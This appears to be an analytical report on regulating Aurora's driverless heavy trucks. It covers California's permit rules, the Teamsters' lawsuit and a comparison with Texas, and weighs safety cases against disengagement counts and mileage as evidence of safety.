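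A company may have to meet the mileage requirement again after it gets its permit. It must seek a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including a change to its operating days. For a heavy truck, a modification requires another 250,000 miles of testing, at least 50,000 of them in California. Aurora could have to repeat this testing many times as it expands.

Every application must include a comprehensive description of the company's safety case, covering 14 topics that include testing, maintenance, remote assistance, cybersecurity and what happens after a crash. California's DMV reviews the substance and may consult outside experts. Before granting a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term Covington notes the rules do not define. The DMV therefore has far more discretion than its Texas counterpart, and Aurora has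 less certainty about what it must show to get a permit.

Driverless heavy trucks may use only routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as warehouses, terminals and fueling stations. The rules also exclude household moves, oversize loads, bulk liquids and hazardous materials that require a warning placard.

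Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Assembly majority leader, said in a statement read at the hearing that she worried the exception for direct routes would bring trucks into neighborhoods. Urmson replied that 90% of the country's warehouses and distribution centers are within two to five miles of a freeway, and that Aurora intended to stay on the main freight corridors. The exception would allow more than Aurora said it planned to do, especially where a warehouse is next to homes.

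During testing, companies must send California's DMV monthly reports on system failures, hard braking, miles traveled and any driverless vehicle that gets stuck in a traffic lane. After deployment, the regular reports become quarterly. Companies must report collisions on the timeline NHTSA sets for its own crash reports. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operating weather, and can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Texas has no equivalent emergency power to suspend an authorization. Since 2014, California has suspended automated vehicle permits 14 times and revoked them three times.

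In August 2026, at about the same time as Kodiak, Aurora received its permit for testing with a safety driver, the first of three stages. The next stage depends on more than Aurora's mileage, because heavy trucks must stop at Highway Patrol weigh stations. Tye Meeks of the Highway Patrol told the June hearing that its inspection facilities were ready for automated trucks with test drivers, but "not currently prepared" for trucks in full autonomy. The agency still had to work out where such trucks would pull over and how officers would inspect them.

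Urmson called the regulations "onerous in some regards" at the hearing, but said they gave Aurora the certainty to keep investing in California. The trade is reasonable for Aurora, which couldn't run heavy driverless trucks in the state before. Its large fleet also makes the mileage requirement easier to meet than it would be for a new competitor.

### The Teamsters' challenge

Teamsters California sued the DMV on August 5, days before Aurora received its permit. The union asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the regulations, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). The petition was pending in mid-August. If the court sets the rules aside, Aurora could lose the legal basis for its permit while the DMV restarts the rulemaking.

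The case is mainly about procedure. California agencies must do a detailed economic study when a regulation's costs or benefits exceed $50 million in the first year after implementation. The DMV did not do one. The union says the DMV avoided the requirement by underestimating the effects, particularly by claiming that automated heavy trucks would eliminate no jobs.

A forecast of zero is implausible over the long term, since the product is designed to remove the driver. It is easier to defend for the first year, because no company can deploy a driverless truck in California until it has completed a million test miles and obtained all three permits. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the court counts the year from the adoption of the rules or from when driverless trucks start hauling freight.

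At the June hearing, Matt Broad of the Teamsters said that heavy trucking employs hundreds of thousands of Californians and that the technology's explicit purpose is to replace them. Urmson answered that automated trucks would take over the least desirable and most dangerous long routes, leaving drivers with shorter trips that get them home at night. He also said the change would take years. Some of Aurora's customers plan to move drivers to local work, but Urmson did not show that there would be enough of it for all current long-haul drivers. A carrier also gains little from removing a driver from a truck if it still employs as many drivers overall.

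Broad pointed out that Aurora also opposes AB 33, Aguiar-Curry's bill to require a human operator for local commercial deliveries. Urmson had just told the committee that Aurora's trucks can't do those deliveries. If so, the bill would have little effect on Aurora now. Its opposition makes more sense if it expects to enter that market later or fears that the requirement would be extended to longer routes. Either reason would weaken the assurance that local jobs are safe.

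On safety, Broad objected that companies write their own safety cases and that the rules require no independent audit or performance threshold. This is largely correct, although the DMV can bring in outside experts and refuse a permit. He also called the allowance for out-of-state miles a loophole, because California has mountain passes, fog and wildfire smoke. The rules partly address this by requiring test miles to cover the conditions in which the truck is meant to operate, but 100,000 miles in California could include very little driving in smoke.

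Broad also said that all the revisions had moved toward what the industry wanted. Many did, but the December 2025 changes included the provision for outside experts, which some commenters objected to over confidentiality.

He cited nearly a thousand collision reports to the DMV as a warning about heavier vehicles. But according to the DMV, of 983 collisions during testing, about 68% caused minor damage and none was fatal. In about 40%, a human driver hit the automated vehicle from behind. These vehicles were not heavy trucks, so the figures cannot settle whether Aurora's trucks are safe. Scott Moura, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the committee that heavy trucks take longer to stop and do more damage when they crash, and that one stuck in a highway lane can be exceedingly dangerous.

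Urmson's main safety evidence was a set of simulations. Aurora recreated about two dozen fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on Interstate 45 in Texas and found that its system, driving the vehicle that caused each crash, would have avoided all of them. Similar simulations for Interstate 5 near Sacramento had the same result. The simulations support the claim that a system that never gets distracted can avoid some human errors. They can't measure how often the system would cause crashes that a human driver would avoid. Urmson acknowledged that Aurora did not yet have statistical evidence from the road.

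Broad asked why a company would oppose keeping a human operator aboard until someone could verify its claims. California requires an operator for the first 500,000 miles, a partial concession to the union. After that, the present rules let the DMV decide whether the evidence is good enough, while the Teamsters want the legislature to set stronger requirements.

### What an Aurora truck needs in each state

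The table compares what the two states require before an Aurora truck can haul freight commercially with nobody aboard.

| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | One authorization, with no expiry date | Three permits, obtained in order |
| Test miles | No minimum | 1,000,000, including 200,000 in California |
| Safety evidence | A signed statement that the truck meets the legal conditions | A description of the safety case, plus data from testing |
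| State's decision | Must approve a complete application | Must be satisfied that the risk is not unreasonable |
| Emergency crews | A plan filed with the Department of Public Safety | A plan filed with the DMV and Highway Patrol |
| Slow local roads | No special limit for driverless trucks | At 25 mph or less, only on a direct route between permitted sites |

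## Should regulators judge driverless trucks by safety cases rather than disengagements or miles driven?

Regulators have good reason to prefer a safety case to a disengagement count. Before a company launches, they should also prefer it to a mileage total, because no developer can drive enough test miles to prove that fatal crashes will be rare. Mileage becomes more informative after launch, as the fleet grows. A safety case is useful only if regulators can see the evidence behind it, and Aurora has published little of its evidence.

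### Disengagement counts

In *Defining Progress in 2020*, Urmson (2020) argued against trusting disengagement rates because the industry had no clear definition of a disengagement and companies kept moving their tests to harder places. He asked whether a rate from 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads was comparable to one from 100 miles in Pittsburgh.

Aurora divides disengagements into two main types. In a "reactionary" disengagement, the safety driver takes over because something unsafe might happen or the vehicle is driving badly, for example by starting a lane change at the wrong moment. In a "policy" disengagement, the driver takes over before a situation that the system hasn't yet learned to handle. Aurora's drivers used to do this before every left turn across oncoming traffic, and stopped once the system could make the turn. A raw count combines the two types, so a company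 can lower its rate by choosing easy roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. Company A drives through construction zones and tells its safety drivers to take over at every lane closure. They take over 80 times for lane closures and another 20 times because they dislike what the truck is doing. When engineers replay all 100 takeovers in simulation, the truck hits something in two of them. Company B stays on an empty interstate and tells its drivers to take over only when they are sure they need to. They take over ten times, and the truck hits something in eight of the replays. Company B's system would have crashed four times as often as Company A's, on an easier road. Yet it looks ten times better by disengagements, because Company B reports one per 10,000 miles and Company A reports one per 1,000.

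Aurora had a motive for disliking disengagement rates. For 2019 it reported 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles in California, or one every 94 miles, and said the rate had barely changed from the year before "by design". For 2020, the robotaxi company Cruise reported one per 28,520 miles, according to The Robot Report. But Waymo, one of the two leaders in California testing, also said the metric had "limited value", so the complaint did not come only from companies with poor numbers. *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, a commentary from the law firm Fenwick, adds that the metric gives companies a reason to prefer road tests to more useful simulations.

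These objections apply to the raw count of disengagements, and a regulator could instead ask for the number of takeovers that prevented a collision. Aurora flags every takeover and may replay it in simulation to see how the system would have coped alone, which could help identify those cases. Waymo's 2020 report gave details of its true safety interventions, according to the blog post *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*. The number would depend on the quality of each company's simulator, but it would at least measure dangerous events.

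### What miles can prove

Beuse, then Aurora's vice president of safety, called accumulating miles a "brute force method" in an interview published by Aurora (2021). He quoted the research organization RAND's finding that proving reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles".

The arithmetic supports him. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a crash, we can rule out any rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

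If a fleet drives 500,000 miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 3 divided by 500,000, or 600 per 100 million miles. Under the first beacon waiver, 34 Aurora trucks covered about that distance in three months. Large trucks in the United States have more than 5,000 fatal crashes a year, according to Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), and drive roughly 300 billion miles. That gives about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a rough estimate that covers every kind of road and includes crashes the truck driver did not cause. So 500,000 miles without a fatal crash would not rule out a rate about 350 times that of large trucks overall.

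The fleet would need to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper bound down to the human rate. That would take the 34 trucks 90 years, or a thousand trucks three years. Many good systems would still fail this test. Trucks exactly as safe as human-driven ones would have about three fatal crashes in 180 million miles on average, and only a 5% chance of having none. Trucks with half the human rate would pass 22% of the time.

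Beuse also argued that after any software or hardware change, the company would have to drive all the miles again. That goes too far, since evidence about braking from earlier miles still applies after a change to how the sensors are cleaned. A safety case has a similar problem, because Aurora has to check that its case still holds whenever it changes the system.

Less severe crashes are common enough for mileage to be useful much sooner. If police record about 100 truck crashes for every fatal one, human-driven trucks have about 1.7 recorded crashes per million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches that rate with 1.8 million crash-free miles. A fleet that had some crashes could also show that it was safer. Over 10 million miles, human-driven trucks would have about 17 recorded crashes. If Aurora's trucks crashed at the same rate, the chance of their having six or fewer would be about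 one in 500. Two hundred trucks, each driving as much as those 34 did, would drive 10 million miles in about ten months.

The comparison would have to use similar roads and weather, and count crashes in the same way for both groups. Urmson (2018) pointed out in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* that most accidents involving human drivers go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. A low rate of minor crashes also wouldn't prove a low rate of fatal ones, because a system could be good at avoiding scrapes and still fail to recognize a person lying in the road. Aurora stages that situation on test tracks because it is so rare.

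In the same 2018 article, Urmson called the number of miles driven "probably the most useful metric", though he thought easy miles were less informative than hard ones. By 2020 he dismissed mileage totals and estimated that one virtual mile could be as insightful as 1,000 on the road. Yet Aurora still advertises its mileage, and at its driverless launch it cited three million autonomous miles from supervised hauls, according to Dallas Innovates' *In U.S. First, Aurora Launches Fully Driverless Trucking Deliveries*.

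This is inconsistent only if Aurora offers the total as evidence of safety rather than just a description of its experience. Even if none involved a fatal crash, three million miles could rule out only fatal crash rates more than about 60 times the human rate, and those trucks had people aboard to prevent crashes. Road miles still matter for finding problems nobody thought to simulate. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* takes a sensible middle position, that a developer may not need tens of millions of miles before deployment but can't rely on tens of thousands, however much it simulates.

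### How Aurora's safety case works

Aurora's safety case begins with the claim that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five principles support this claim. The table paraphrases them from Aurora (2023), with examples based mainly on Aurora's *Leading with Safety* (2022).

| Principle | What Aurora claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G1 Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works | It detects pedestrians and reacts to them |
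| G2 Fail-Safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | It copes with losing data from a laser sensor |
| G3 Continuously Improving | Aurora evaluates and corrects problems that pose an unreasonable risk | Staff investigate a rise in hard braking |
| G4 Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | It withstands a cyberattack |
| G5 Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy | Employees can report safety concerns |

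Aurora uses "acceptably safe" to mean that it has reduced the risk enough for everyday use and that some risk remains. Its *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) explains the idea using non-slip showers and seat belts as examples, but sets no maximum crash rate.

Aurora splits each principle into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) describes evidence about the product, such as test results, and evidence about the process, such as audits of whether staff followed the company's procedures. Aurora then selects the claims that apply to a particular use. A vehicle with a safety driver needs about 200 claims, a driverless one almost 500, and a driverless one that a customer owns and operates about 550, according to Aurora (2022). When nobody is in the cab, Aurora removes the claims about training the safety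 driver and adds claims about how the truck brings itself to a safe stop.

*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) traces an example from the top claim down to the evidence. Claim G5, below the top claim, is that the company is trustworthy. Claim G5.1.1.1.3, several levels further down, is that Aurora keeps reviewing current industry standards and best practices and records how it follows them. Aurora might support this claim with a procedure for finding new standards, a library of the ones it has identified, and records of how it conforms to them. Beuse and Lieu would also expect evidence under G1 that engineers had traced the standards to vehicle requirements.

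Aurora deliberately left out of claim G5.1.1.1.3 which standards it must follow, so that it can drop an outdated one without rewriting its argument. As a result, Aurora could satisfy the claim with a well-kept library of poorly chosen standards. A reviewer would have to look at the library to see whether the standards were chosen well.

A team at Aurora gathers the evidence for each claim, and the company assesses whether it is sufficient. The Safety Review Board, a group of Aurora's senior leaders, then decides whether to go ahead, impose restrictions or postpone. Aurora (2024) reported in slides that its measure of progress toward closing the Dallas–Houston case was 93% in January 2024. Beuse (2025), in *Guiding the Industry*, wrote that Aurora had used its framework to validate the decision to launch in April 2025 and had closed safety cases for multiple product releases.

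A safety case can be closed even if the truck has failed some tests. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, published the month before the launch, explains that when a requirement fails, the company can resolve the resulting risk, reduce it or have the board accept it. Every developer has to accept some risk, but it matters a great deal which risks Aurora's board accepted.

According to the report, the trucks cruise at 65 mph and can reach 75. At launch they could run driverless in sustained winds of up to 25 mph, and Aurora keeps them off icy roads. They have backup steering, braking, power and computing. Remote staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it.

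Aurora discloses much less about results. The report's section on safety indicators uses hard braking as an example but omits Aurora's rate and the level that would prompt an investigation. The section on launch decisions mentions a threshold for acceptable performance but gives neither its value nor the number of failed requirements that the board accepted. The public version of the framework includes only the top four levels of claims, which are too general to check against a test result.

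### The 29 crashes on Interstate 45

Aurora does publish results from the Interstate 45 simulation that Urmson cited to California lawmakers. Beuse (2023) explains in *Preventing fatal collisions* that Aurora examined fatal collisions on its Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022 that involved human-driven Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class. In 29 of them, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the crash, and Aurora says its system would have prevented all 29. Aurora also varied the speeds and positions of the vehicles, and Beuse reports "consistently strong performance" without giving numbers.

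The 29 crashes exclude any that began with a vehicle the Aurora Driver could not have been driving. Beuse doesn't give the total number of fatal crashes Aurora examined, so we can't tell what share of them the system might have prevented. Even if the 29 were a random sample of truck-initiated crashes, a system that prevented all 29 could still fail to prevent up to about 10% of truck-initiated crashes in general.

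The sample also consists entirely of situations that a human driver handled badly. A sober, attentive driver might have avoided many of the same crashes. Waymo (2022) addresses this by comparing its system with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. Aurora's published accounts of the I-45 work include no such comparison, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from simply paying attention.

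Aurora's later study of 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California made a narrower claim, that its system "would not have caused" any of them. Aurora warned that its simulations might differ in detail from the real crashes. In one crash, a passenger vehicle hit a pedestrian who was tending to a disabled car. In Aurora's simulation, its system entered from a ramp and merged beside another vehicle while avoiding the pedestrian. That may be a harder test, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the original crash.

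These limits matter more when someone uses the result in a political argument, as Interiano did in January 2026. He cited the 29 crashes in support of federal legislation and wrote that "autonomous trucks" would have avoided every one. He didn't mention how Aurora had selected the crashes, and he applied a result about one company's system to autonomous trucks in general.

### Who checks the safety case?

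Aurora writes its own safety case, judges the evidence and decides when to launch. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) called autonomous vehicle companies "essentially self-regulated" for this reason. Aurora has tried to address this concern by hiring outside reviewers. In 2024 the testing company TÜV SÜD spent two months auditing how Aurora manages safety, interviewed Urmson and randomly selected employees, and concluded that the company exceeded industry guidance. But the audit covered the organization, so it could not establish how well the trucks drive.

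Edge Case, a safety engineering firm, reviewed Aurora's safety case over three months in 2026. It found the case well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. It examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. Aurora hired the firm, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he does not select projects or influence reports. The announcement doesn't list the claims in the sample or any faults the reviewers found. The review is better evidence than Aurora's word alone, but a regulator would want to see the full findings.

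A company can also choose a launch date first and build the safety case to fit it. In February 2025, Aurora was publicly committed to an April launch while it was still finalizing its safety case, Trucking Dive reported. Aurora had pledged not to launch until the case was closed, and a target date is not evidence of bad faith. But the executives who would have had to explain a delay to investors also decided whether the evidence was good enough.

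One safeguard is to require someone to argue against the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) does this for claims like Aurora's G3.1, which is that the company measures safety indicators and uses them to monitor safety. The paper treats such a claim as open to challenge and looks for "defeaters", facts that would undermine it. For example, Aurora might track hard braking carefully but miss a danger that never causes any. A regulator could require companies to submit the strongest challenges to their own safety cases, along with their answers.

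At one claim a day, a single agency reviewer would need about two working years to review almost 500 claims, plus time for the thousands of pieces of evidence that support them. Beuse and Lieu acknowledge that safety cases can be hard to understand, and suggest that companies write a report summarizing the argument and evidence. That would help, but the company would choose what went into it. Reviewing a sample of claims is more practical, provided the regulator picks the sample and can see all the evidence for it. An agency short of staff could also call in outside experts, as California's rules allow.

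### Should safety cases be mandatory?

Aurora has not always wanted regulators to require safety cases. Aurora's *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) states that a completed safety case is not "a regulatory framework". In 2023, Beuse and Lieu called a mandate "inadvisable" because companies might treat safety cases as a box to check, and enforcement would further reduce their value. By 2026, Aurora was backing federal bills that address safety cases, and its trade group wanted NHTSA to require them. Aurora may have changed its mind, or it may prefer a federal requirement to a different rule in each state.

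The 2023 concern is reasonable, since a company that expects a regulator to use its safety case against it has a reason to leave out its doubts. But mandates have worked in other industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore operators, and Britain then required them by law. Voluntary safety cases also give the least protection against careless companies, because those companies are the least likely to write good ones.

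Regulators can supplement safety cases with data on how the trucks perform in use. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a British study, recommends combining lagging indicators, such as crash statistics, with leading ones that give earlier warning. Leading indicators produce far more data, so a regulator could use them while a fleet is still too small for its crash rate to be reliable. The regulator could also limit a company to a small fleet at first and allow more trucks as their measured performance justified it.

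NHTSA is considering a standard driving test, which would hold every company to the same pass mark. Aurora objects that no single test can cover every aspect of an automated vehicle's safety. That is true, and developers could also tune their systems to a test they knew in advance. But Aurora's executives can accept the risk when a truck fails one of the company's own requirements, and no company could waive its own failure on a government test.
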